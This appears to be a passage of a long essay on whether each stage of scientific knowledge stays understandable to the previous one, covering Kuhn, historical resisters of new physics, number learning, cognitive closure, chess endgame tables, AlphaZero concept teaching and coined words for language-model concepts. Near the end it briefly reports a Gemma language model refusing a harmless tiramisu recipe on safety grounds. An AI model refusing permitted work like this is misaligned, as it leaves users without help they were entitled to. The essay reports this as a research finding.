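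Kuhn also changed his mind about how a historian comes to understand an older theory. He had described it as a special type of translation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he withdrew this and called it language learning. No sentence in Newton's vocabulary expresses what Aristotle meant when he denied that a void was possible, but a Newtonian can still learn to use Aristotle's terms and keep them separate from the modern ones. On this view, a physicist cannot state a new theory in the old theory's words, but a predecessor who is willing to learn new words can still come to understand it. Kuhn's later position is therefore much less of a threat to the assumption about neighbouring stages.

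Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that even the old words refer to real things more often than Kuhn allowed. His example was the chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and who called a gas he had discovered "dephlogisticated air". There is no phlogiston, so if the phrase means air with its phlogiston removed, it refers to nothing. But when Priestley wrote about breathing the gas he had made by heating a red compound of mercury, he was referring to the gas itself, which was oxygen. Kitcher concluded that readers can work out what an earlier scientist was talking about by considering each use of a term separately.

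Kuhn replied that Priestley had used one term for what he took to be one substance, so a translation that put "oxygen" in some places and an empty phrase in others would hide why Priestley thought his sentences supported each other. Kuhn and his opponent seem to be right about different things. Priestley told Antoine Lavoisier about the experiment over dinner in Paris in 1774, and Lavoisier had no trouble repeating it. Yet Priestley defended phlogiston until he died thirty years later, so the two men never agreed on a theory even though they could both follow the same procedure.

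### Old equations return as limits

Physicists have their own reply to Kuhn. Early in quantum theory, Niels Bohr's correspondence principle required quantum predictions to merge with the older ones where those had worked, such as for very large electron orbits. People now use the name for a general demand that a new theory reproduce the old theory's successful equations as a limiting case.

Momentum is a good illustration. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m and speed v has momentum

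p = mv,

and in special relativity it has

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²).

When v is smaller than the speed of light c, we can write the second formula as a series:

p = mv (1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + ...).

As v/c approaches zero, everything in the brackets after the 1 disappears, leaving Newton's formula. For the Earth, which moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, the correction is about five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light it is 15 per cent, and at 99 per cent of the speed of light a body's momentum is about seven times what Newton's formula gives. With these numbers, a relativist can show a Newtonian why mv had always worked and at what speeds it would start to fail.

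However, the series gives the Newtonian no reason to believe in the square root, whose derivation starts from premises about light and time that a Newtonian rejects. It also recovers the old equation but not the old concepts. According to Shapere's *Incommensurability* (1998), Kuhn and Feyerabend both considered the two concepts of mass too different to be compared at all. That is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's own denials, but the concepts do differ. Newton's mass is a quantity of matter, so the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the energy inside a system also contributes to its mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces have about 0.1 per cent less mass than what went in, even after they have slowed to everyday speeds.

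At walking pace, relativity recovers Newton's momentum to a close approximation, but it does not recover his notion of time. Two observers who pass each other at a low speed v disagree about which distant events are happening at the same moment. The disagreement is about vx/c², where x is the distance to the events. It is far too small to notice across a room, but it grows with distance. Two people who pass each other in the street at a metre per second disagree by about three days over what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away.

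Feyerabend concluded from such changes of meaning that nobody can deduce classical mechanics from relativity, and hence that relativity cannot explain why classical mechanics succeeded. He had a point about the words, but experimenters could still test the theories against each other. From 1901 Walter Kaufmann bent beams of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and physicists who disagreed about what mass was could all compare their formulas with the marks on his photographic plates. In 1906 his results seemed to rule out the relativistic formula, which the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published before Einstein. Lorentz was ready to abandon his theory because of these results, but later measurements supported the formula.

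### Gravity without a mechanism

Physicists trained in Descartes's physics thought that one body could move another only by touching it. Newton's *Principia* described the sun pulling on the planets across millions of miles, with nothing known to carry the force between them.

Christiaan Huygens, a leading mathematical physicist, had no difficulty with Newton's calculations. In his *Discourse on the Cause of Gravity* (1690), he accepted that the planets' weight towards the sun falls off with the square of the distance, and that this accounts for their orbits. But he did not accept that every particle of matter attracts every other, and he told Leibniz that year that the principle of attraction seemed absurd to him. He instead explained weight by a fluid that circles the Earth in all directions, about 17 times as fast as the equator turns, and pushes heavier things down because it tends to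 fly outwards.

Huygens worked out how his disagreement with Newton about gravity would affect the Earth's shape, which required following Newton's reasoning in detail. A spinning Earth bulges at the equator. If each part of a uniform Earth attracts every other part, as Newton held, the equatorial radius is about one part in 230 longer than the polar one. If gravity pulls towards the centre with the same strength everywhere, as Huygens assumed, the difference is one part in 578. The modern value is about one in 298, because the Earth is denser towards the middle.

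Leibniz could do the mathematics too, and in 1689 he published his own derivation of the inverse-square law from a whirling fluid. But around 1713 he was calling Newton's theory "barbaric physics". Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, quotes the remark in *Explanatory Ore*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), alongside the postscript that Newton added to the *Principia* in 1713. In it, Newton wrote that he could not find the reason for gravity's properties and would not make one up. He considered it enough that gravity exists and that its laws account for the motions of the planets and the sea.

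Huygens and Leibniz wanted an explanation that Newton did not have either. In a 1693 letter, he called it absurd to suppose that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to carry the force. Newton explained what he had, and his critics understood it but objected that the most important part was missing. This should therefore not count as a case where people who had reached a new stage understood something but could not explain it.

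### Kelvin asks for a model

The next case is stranger, because the older physicist had helped build the new theory. In the 1840s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed that the equations for the flow of heat also describe electric attraction, and James Clerk Maxwell started partly from this result. In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell imagined space as filled with spinning cells, with small wheels between them to keep neighbouring cells from rubbing. Using electrical measurements, he calculated that a disturbance would travel through this medium at about 193,000 miles a second, close to the best measurement of the speed of light at the time, about 195,600. He inferred that light was a disturbance in the same medium. Three years later he published the theory again without the wheels, keeping the equations but leaving open how the medium was built.

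Kelvin never became comfortable with electromagnetic theory without a mechanical model of wheels. In lectures at Baltimore in 1884, he said that he was not satisfied until he could make a mechanical model of a thing, and that he could not understand the electromagnetic theory because he could not make one "all the way through". He had the mathematical ability, having worked out how signals spread out as they travel along an undersea telegraph cable. He was also moved by evidence, and after Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electric waves in the late 1880s, he wrote the preface to the English edition of Hertz's papers. But in 1896 he told a colleague that he had not had "a moment's peace or happiness" about electromagnetic theory for fifty years.

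Kelvin's demand was a reasonable test of understanding. Someone who can build a model can usually tell what will happen when a part changes, which is close to De Regt's test of recognising a theory's consequences without exact calculation. But Kelvin assumed that a mechanical model was the only way to pass the test. Younger physicists learned to pass it with fields, and Hertz remarked that Maxwell's theory was simply Maxwell's system of equations. In 1905 Einstein called the ether superfluous, which removed the medium that a mechanical model would have described.

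### Lorentz and the true time

If any physicist was well placed to understand special relativity, it was Lorentz. He was trying to explain why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In 1895 he found that the equations for a moving body became much simpler if he replaced the time t with a "local time",

t′ = t − vx/c².

The second term gives the disagreement over Andromeda. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical convenience and believed that t, the time of a clock at rest in the ether, was the real time. By 1904 he had almost the full set of equations that Einstein derived the following year. He reached them through assumptions about how matter behaves when moving through the ether. Einstein started from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion and that light has the same speed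 for all of them. He treated t and t′ as equally valid times.

Lorentz already knew the calculations behind relativity, because many of them were his. He also understood Einstein's reasoning, lectured on it at Leiden, and could state exactly where the two of them differed. In a note to the second edition of his *Theory of Electrons*, he wrote that he had failed to find relativity chiefly because he clung to the idea that only t was the true time. The note is strong evidence that he understood the explanation. Even so, in lectures in 1913 he admitted that he preferred the older view, in which the ether has some substance and "at the same time" needs no qualification. He regarded the choice as a matter of philosophy, since the two views made the same predictions.

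Lorentz then did original work on general relativity. This is encouraging for step-by-step explainability, because he could learn and use the next stage without having fully accepted the previous one. It also shows that asking people whether they believe an advance is a poor test of whether they understand it.

### Einstein and the quantum

Twenty years later Einstein was himself one of the older generation. He had helped start quantum theory in 1905 by proposing that light sometimes behaves as a stream of particles, but he did not like what others made of it in the 1920s.

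Strevens explains quantum mechanics by separating what physicists can calculate from what they can picture. Before anyone measures an electron's position, the electron is in a superposition, a kind of mix of being in many places at once. A mathematical object called a wave function describes the mix exactly, and Schrödinger's equation determines how the wave function changes. A measurement finds the electron in a single place, and Max Born's rule gives the probability of each place. Schrödinger and Louis de Broglie at first hoped that wave functions might be literal waves in some medium. But the wave function for two particles needs a space of six dimensions, and for ten particles it needs thirty, while physical space has only three. So they had to give up that picture, and no other familiar one has replaced it.

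Einstein argued about this with Bohr at the Solvay conferences in Brussels in 1927 and 1930. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest compared him to a jack-in-the-box, jumping out every morning with another counterexample. In 1930 Einstein imagined a box full of light with a clock that opens a shutter just long enough to let out one particle. Weighing the box before and after would give the particle's energy, and the clock would give the moment it left, but quantum mechanics forbids knowing both precisely. After working on this overnight, Bohr answered that weighing the box moves it up or down in the Earth's gravity, and that by Einstein's own theory a clock's rate depends on its height, as with the satellite clocks. The uncertainty this causes is just what quantum mechanics requires.

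In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen found a better objection. Quantum mechanics allows two particles to fly apart so that measuring the position of one lets you predict the position of the other, and the same is true of momentum. They argued that if measuring the first particle cannot disturb the distant second one, the second must have had both properties all along. They concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete, because it doesn't assign the particle both. In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory in which each particle's own properties determine its measurement results, regardless of what is measured on the distant one, can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments since the 1970s have agreed with quantum mechanics.

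Einstein's expectations about quantum mechanics were wrong, but he understood the theory well enough to find its most surprising consequence before its supporters did. He lacked a satisfactory account of what the theory meant, and its supporters had none to give him. Richard Feynman, a generation younger and one of the theory's masters, thought it safe to say that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Roger Penrose has said that it makes "absolutely no sense".

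### Whose standard of explanation?

In each of these four cases, the older physicist could follow the new theory's arguments and calculate with it, but found it unsatisfactory as an explanation. The historian Peter Dear holds that there are "no timeless, ahistorical criteria" for what satisfies the understanding. If he is right, the standard for what counts as an explanation also changes from one stage to the next.

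Strevens illustrates the idea with an imaginary visit to Atlantis, whose philosophers consider a fact explained when the sentence stating it rhymes with their theory. When the visitor tells them that explaining something means finding its causes, they conclude that the visitor's theories must be wrong. Strevens thinks that real thinkers once disagreed almost this much about what counts as an explanation. Aristotle believed that an animal's organs work together because of its *psuche*, a form that organises the body for the animal's own good. A microscope could not have settled a disagreement between Aristotle and a modern biologist, because Aristotle thought the small-scale structure of tissue was the wrong kind of thing to explain life.

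But Strevens, unlike Dear and Kuhn, believes that this stopped with Newton. From then on, scientists needed only what he calls shallow explanation, which means deriving what people observe from a theory's causal principles. They could argue about whether those principles made sense to anyone without holding up their work. Philosophers' intuitions kept changing. By 1786, Kant thought that action by contact made no sense unless forces acted across space to keep bodies from overlapping. In Strevens's account, such intuitions no longer decided which theories scientists would use. He points out that quantum mechanics spread quickly with hardly any resistance, and that the new textbooks barely mentioned the quarrel between Bohr and Einstein.

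Strevens's account fits the profession better than it fits individual physicists. Einstein could use quantum mechanics and still complain about its foundations, as the account predicts. Kelvin fits it less well. He held back from accepting a theory for years because it failed a test that had supposedly gone out of use in 1713, though his colleagues did not wait for him to accept it.

The disagreement matters to anyone who argues from small steps. Physicists explained all four steps if explaining means giving a derivation that a competent predecessor can follow, but none of them if it means satisfying the predecessor's own idea of what an explanation should be. If each generation may use its own idea, the meaning of "explain" changes along the chain. Every step could then count as a success to the people who took it, even if someone at stage 0 would not recognize the final result as an explanation.

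These four cases are limited evidence for two reasons. Huygens, Leibniz, Kelvin, Lorentz and Einstein were among the ablest physicists in history and had years to think about the new theories, so an ordinary physicist of the older stage would probably have understood less. They are also famous in these stories because they resisted the new theories, and we need larger samples to find out how common such resistance was.

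### One funeral at a time

Max Planck, who started quantum theory in 1900, thought it was normal for scientists to keep resisting a new theory. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If this were generally true, the chain would move forward only because young people learn the new stage from the start, and explaining it to the older generation would be futile.

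Planck was thinking of his own youth. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a plant physiology review that discusses his remark, recounts his complaint that his 1879 thesis on thermodynamics had no effect on the physicists of the day. Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it, and Hermann von Helmholtz apparently never read it. An explanation has not really been tried on people who don't read it. The physics community also accepted his ideas without waiting for his opponents to die. This took little more than ten years, with help from Ludwig Boltzmann, who was fourteen years older than Planck.

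David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in 1978 on Darwin's *Origin of Species*. They used writings and other records to find out when British scientists who were adults when the book appeared in 1859 came to accept that species evolve. Most did so within ten years, and among these, age made no difference to how quickly they changed their minds. Those who still had not accepted evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a similar study of the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, which found that age had no influence.

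These results count against Planck, because a decade is too short for one generation to replace another. They also suggest that ordinary scientists could learn a revolutionary idea in mid-career from people who already held it. But Hull and his colleagues recorded acceptance rather than understanding, so they could have counted someone as a convert who had not grasped, or did not agree with, the central argument of Darwin's book. Many of his readers came to believe in evolution while doubting natural selection, his explanation of how it happens.

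In geology, by contrast, older scientists were at first quicker to accept a new theory. Peter Messeri studied the publications of 96 North American earth scientists from around the time that plate tectonics replaced the belief that continents stay put. Those who had adopted the idea of moving continents by 1963, when it was still disreputable, had been in the field 19 years longer on average than those who had not. Younger scientists adopted it faster only after 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor had made it respectable. They probably held back at first because they had more to lose by saying they agreed. It is unlikely that they found the idea harder to understand than their older colleagues did in 1963 and easier a few years later.

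The largest test concerns everyday science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used a program that measures how similar papers are in topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of comparable scientists who were still alive and compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups after each death, excluding the dead scientist's own papers.

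Papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, and papers by everybody else rose by about 9 per cent. The rise was steepest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that would end up in the top 1 per cent by citations. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. The growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work, although they dealt with its central topics and didn't generally overturn its results.

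This is very little evidence about whether the dead scientists could have understood the newcomers, though it seems to support Planck. Nobody asked them, and in many cases the newcomers had not yet written anything for them to read. The stars had not obviously been blocking newcomers either. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure, since the effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent one. There is weaker evidence that collaborators with influence over funding and journals could keep newcomers out after a star's death. The study is also about normal science, within a framework that everybody in the field already shared. Azoulay and colleagues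 note that earlier research found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

Age seems to affect what people choose to work on. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, an analysis of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946, found that younger researchers are more likely to build on recent ideas. But the papers most likely to build on recent ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the laboratory. So at least some senior scientists understand new ideas well enough to supervise the people who try them out.

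## How a learner acquires ideas that the old vocabulary cannot express

Most explanations combine ideas the learner already has. A pupil who knows what "flat", "shape", "straight", "side" and "seven" mean can understand a teacher who says that a heptagon is a flat shape with seven straight sides. But if two theories are incommensurable, a teacher can't define some of the new theory's terms by combining old ones, and it is hard to see what else the teacher could say to explain them.

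The induction from small steps assumes in premise 2 that people can always learn the next stage, so it would fail if they had no way to acquire even one essential concept.

### How children learn to count

Young children seem to acquire a concept of this kind, the whole numbers, before they start school. In her 2004 essay *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey uses "bootstrapping" to mean learning that gives people more powerful ways to represent things than they had at the start. She admits that the name is odd, because nobody can pull themselves up by their own bootstraps, but many people have argued that this kind of learning is impossible too. Her best-known example is how children learn the whole numbers, which she explained at length in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009).

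Babies can keep track of about three separate objects. If a baby watches two dolls go behind a screen, and the screen then drops to show only one, the baby looks longer than if both are there. Babies can also estimate the size of larger collections, but only roughly. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Neither ability lets a baby represent exactly seven things, or the difference between seven and eight.

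In Carey's account, the child starts by memorising words. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four, five" with no more understanding than if the words were "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". Carey calls these words placeholders. To the child, "five" means only the word that comes after "four".

The child then learns what the first few number words mean, one at a time. The psychologist Karen Wynn asked children to hand over a certain number of toys. Some gave one toy when she asked for one, but grabbed a handful when she asked for any other number. Months later, such children also get "two" right, and then "three". Carey thinks they remember a sample set for each word and match new sets against it, object by object.

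This method stops working beyond three or four objects, because the child can't keep track of more. But the child now knows a list of words and the sizes of a few sets, and can notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. At about three and a half or four years old, the child extends this pattern to the rest of the list. "Seven" now means one more than six, and the child can count out seven toys.

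If Carey is right, people who never learn a counting list should have trouble with exact numbers. The Pirahã, who live in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues showed Pirahã adults a row of spools of thread and asked them to lay out the same number of balloons. They did this well while they could see the spools, but made more mistakes when they had to remember them. The adults clearly understood what it meant for two rows to match, but they lacked a tool for carrying an exact number in memory.

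### Fodor's objection and Carey's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onwards that nobody can learn a basic concept. On his view, we learn what a word means by making a guess and testing it. A child might guess that "seven" means one more than six. But a child who can make this guess can already think "one more than six", and so has only learned which word goes with an idea they already had. Fodor concluded that we are born with our basic concepts and that learning cannot give us a more powerful set.

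In 2006, Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield made a related objection to Carey's account, that three examples do not determine how a pattern continues. What the child has seen also fits a system that eventually starts again, like the hours on a clock, where one comes after twelve. To choose the ordinary numbers, the child would already need something like the idea that every number is followed by a new one.

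Carey replies that people can learn without testing guesses about meaning. A child who memorises the counting list learns a set of symbols related by their order, without guessing what the words stand for. That order gives each symbol part of its meaning before the child connects it to anything else. The child later makes that connection using existing abilities, such as matching objects and noticing analogies. Carey accepts that some such abilities must be innate, but being able to notice an analogy is different from already having the concept it leads to.

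Her reply seems to answer Fodor's general argument, since a symbol can enter the mind without a definition. However, children may not make the final leap as quickly as she describes. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out sets correctly did not know how the number changed when someone added one object to a set. Later work by Barner's group suggests that children usually realise at about six, some two years after they learn to count, that they can always add one more. This also partly answers Rips and his colleagues, since perhaps children who have just learned to count have not yet settled how the numbers go on.

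If new ideas can arrive in this way, a teacher doesn't have to define them in the pupil's old terms. The teacher can introduce symbols and rules for using them, and the pupil can learn what they mean later. But this is slow. Children typically need a year or more to get from "one" to counting, although they hear the words every day. A fixed listener like Newton, with only an afternoon, could get no further than the placeholders. The method suits a moving listener, though even that listener may use the new words correctly long before understanding them.

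### Are some ideas closed to us?

Fodor also thought that any finite mind has a structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people can't think. The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this into a theory of cognitive closure, in which a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He suggests that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that consciousness doesn't come from the brain in this way. If he is right, the explanation is a natural one, but people can't understand it, just as a dog can't understand prime numbers.

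Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that McGinn and his allies confuse being unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world with having an accurate theory that nobody can grasp intuitively. For example, mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one. McGinn's evidence is mostly that people get confused when they think about mind and brain. Quantum mechanics also confuses people, yet its predictions are extremely accurate, so confusion alone is weak evidence that people can't form an accurate theory.

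Boudry and colleagues add that an isolated brain is the wrong thing to examine, because writing extends memory, mathematics and computers let scientists model the climate, and large groups understand experiments that no member understands in full. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that human brains, which evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, could never cope with curved space-time. People have since come to understand it, although their brains have hardly changed.

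Intuition can improve too. A student of quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even simple results, but an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake, which is close to De Regt's test for understanding. Physicists also build one analogy on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The solar system had itself once been hard to imagine, and Newton had explained it by comparing an orbiting body to a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to make each advance harder rather than stop progress completely.

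This is a good argument against declaring in advance that a subject is beyond human understanding. But they also ask McGinn's side to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools will ever help. Nobody could show that about tools that don't exist yet, so the failure to show it is little evidence either way about whether limits exist. They accept that there may one day be theories that nobody can grasp. If every step must end with someone grasping the whole theory, such a theory can stop a chain as surely as an absolute limit would.

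### When the trouble is only memory or time

The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Given enough paper and time, a person can carry out any calculation a computer can. If a superior mind also works by computation, Deutsch thinks it can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by building machines.

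A person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, assesses each position with a neural network that does roughly 1.4 billion multiplications. Someone doing one multiplication a second without stopping would finish a single position in about 45 years, and would then know who was likely to win but not why. Deutsch claims that people could also create the explanation. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from their ability to do the arithmetic.

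His argument does show why the kind of obstacle a learner faces matters. Paper, computers, colleagues and better teaching all help when the learner is short of memory or time. More paper won't help a learner who lacks a concept, because something like bootstrapping has to happen first. McGinn's closure would be a third case, in which no help is enough, but there is no agreed example of it. An idea that takes 300 years to learn is just as far out of reach in practice, unless somebody finds a shorter route.

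Even if people can learn any idea, they may have to work out how to handle each new one as it comes. Kaarel Hänni, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *alignment is infinite*, a note about how a civilisation should make itself smarter. Hänni thinks there is an endless variety of new ways of thinking, and that no fixed procedure could decide in advance which to adopt and how to use them safely. People often have to try out a way of thinking before they can understand it. For example, it is hard to imagine anyone before Euclid understanding what it would mean to do mathematics from axioms without inventing the method themselves. Logicians such as Gödel learned some of the most important facts about the method two thousand years later.

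But the example also suggests that late understanding can be harmless, since mathematicians did well with axioms for those two thousand years without knowing Gödel's theorems. Late understanding is dangerous only if something can go badly wrong in the meantime. Hänni believes it can with machines smarter than people, and argues that it is better for people to become smarter themselves. Hänni's view also makes premise 2 harder to justify in advance, since people can't examine ideas they haven't developed yet.

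### The human window

Some AI researchers expect training to find ideas that science would not, and chess is the easiest place to see what people can do with such discoveries. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs brought to a conference in Toronto a computer-generated table of the best move in every position where one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook, about four million positions in all. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and chess masters were used to doing so. But van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence. They wanted to know the main ideas behind it, but nobody, including Thompson, could explain them.

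Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used this case to explain what he called the human window. There are many ways to write a correct program for the ending. At one extreme, the program contains only the rules of chess and searches through all possible continuations. A person can easily understand this program but would run out of memory after a few moves if they tried to carry it out. At the other extreme is Thompson's table, where a person could look up moves like numbers in a telephone directory but would find no reasons for them. Programs between these extremes sort positions into types and set a smaller goal for each, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The human window is the part of this range where people can both understand a program and carry it out. Michie thought researchers should find out whether each task has such a window and, if it does, build their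 systems inside it.

A ten-year-old chess player knows every idea in the table, including the moves and the goal. The table is still baffling because nobody has compressed its four million correct answers into a few reasons. A result can therefore be opaque to experts even when they have all the vocabulary needed to state it.

People can learn at least some of what such a table contains through study. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's program with the queen, but failed to do so within the fifty moves the rules allow. After a couple of weeks of study, he tried again from a different position and succeeded with no moves to spare. In the 1990s another grandmaster, John Nunn, wrote three books explaining endings that Thompson's tables had solved. Study probably cannot always work, however. Computers have since found endings with seven pieces in which the winning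 side needs more than 500 perfect moves, few of which make any sense to grandmasters.

Michie was worried about more than games. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept human operators to step in if it went wrong. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing under computer control, and at first they were tempted to intervene when it was running well. Once they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

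### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that much of what its network represented corresponded closely to human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four current or former world champions.

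When AlphaZero assesses a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. They looked for the simplest weights that gave a higher total throughout the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it had considered and rejected. They searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned near the end of its training.

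The researchers then filtered out candidate concepts that were not teachable or not new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 in every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

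Each grandmaster got puzzles for three or four of these concepts. They solved one batch unaided, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described the concepts to them. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
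|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues say the puzzles all involve, roughly, exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to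 improve one's own pieces over the long term, but that this description may not capture the whole idea.

The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use an idea that nobody could state precisely, as children learn to use number words. But the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the changes they report imply at least 0.3. Even so, the gain would be unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, but they made that comparison only for the AI student, which learned more from the concept positions. The result is also limited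 to concepts that another machine had already learned from examples, because the study filtered out the rest.

Evidence from the game of Go is broader but less direct. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised experts. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of human play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after programs became superhuman, as players tried more new moves. Some of this improvement probably comes from memorised openings, so it is stronger evidence that experts can use machine discoveries than that they understand them.

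### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, so they had no name for what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and for human concepts that machines get wrong. They argue that calling something inside a network "sentiment" makes researchers too ready to assume that it is the same as human sentiment, while an unfamiliar word reminds them to check. They also argue that long descriptions in ordinary English are not an adequate substitute for new words, because people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats.

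Hewitt and colleagues' method works on language models, which turn every word into a list of numbers. They add a new word and adjust only its numbers until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In two of their tests, the researchers taught a human concept to Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked in plain English for answers of at least several hundred words, Gemma never met the requirement, but it often did when they replaced "ensure" with a new word. In the other test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within 40 tries more than 99 per cent of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding it even after 100 tries. Its guesses became much more varied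 when the researchers used a word trained to mean "diverse".

Another test tried to convey a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored its own answers, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to capture the difference between the answers it scored highly and the rest. A request for a tiramisu recipe with a lot of this quality produced an effusive recipe. A request for the opposite produced a refusal on safety grounds, which fits Gemma's tendency to give refusals low scores. The effect on its scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. Knowing what a model rates as good is useful, but ordinary English was enough to describe what this word meant, so nobody had to learn a new concept.

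Carey's work suggests that a single new word may not be enough to learn a truly foreign concept. "Seven" can serve as a placeholder because it has a fixed place in the counting list, which a child can use to work out its meaning. A newly coined word at first has no related words to help a learner in this way. People might need to learn a group of machine terms together, as Kuhn thought they had to learn "force" and "mass".

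A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asks models what the new words mean. The researchers trained one word to produce incorrect answers, asked the model questions about it, and had Google's Gemini summarise the replies. The summary correctly described the behaviour, although not every question was useful for every word. The researchers also tested such descriptions by substituting them for the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Where it did, plain English was sufficient, as critics of the original proposal would expect. But some of the models' own synonyms produced the behaviour even though they looked unrelated to human readers. These are better candidates for machine concepts that we lack words for, but neither paper tested whether people can learn what they mean by using them.

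## How mathematics keeps long chains of results understandable

Long chains of explanations should be easier to keep understandable in mathematics than in any other field. Mathematicians mostly agree about what counts as a proof, whereas physicists argued for decades about what counts as an explanation. In principle, a reader can check every line of a proof. Mathematicians have also been building on one another's results for more than two thousand years.

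### Kitcher's chain of practices

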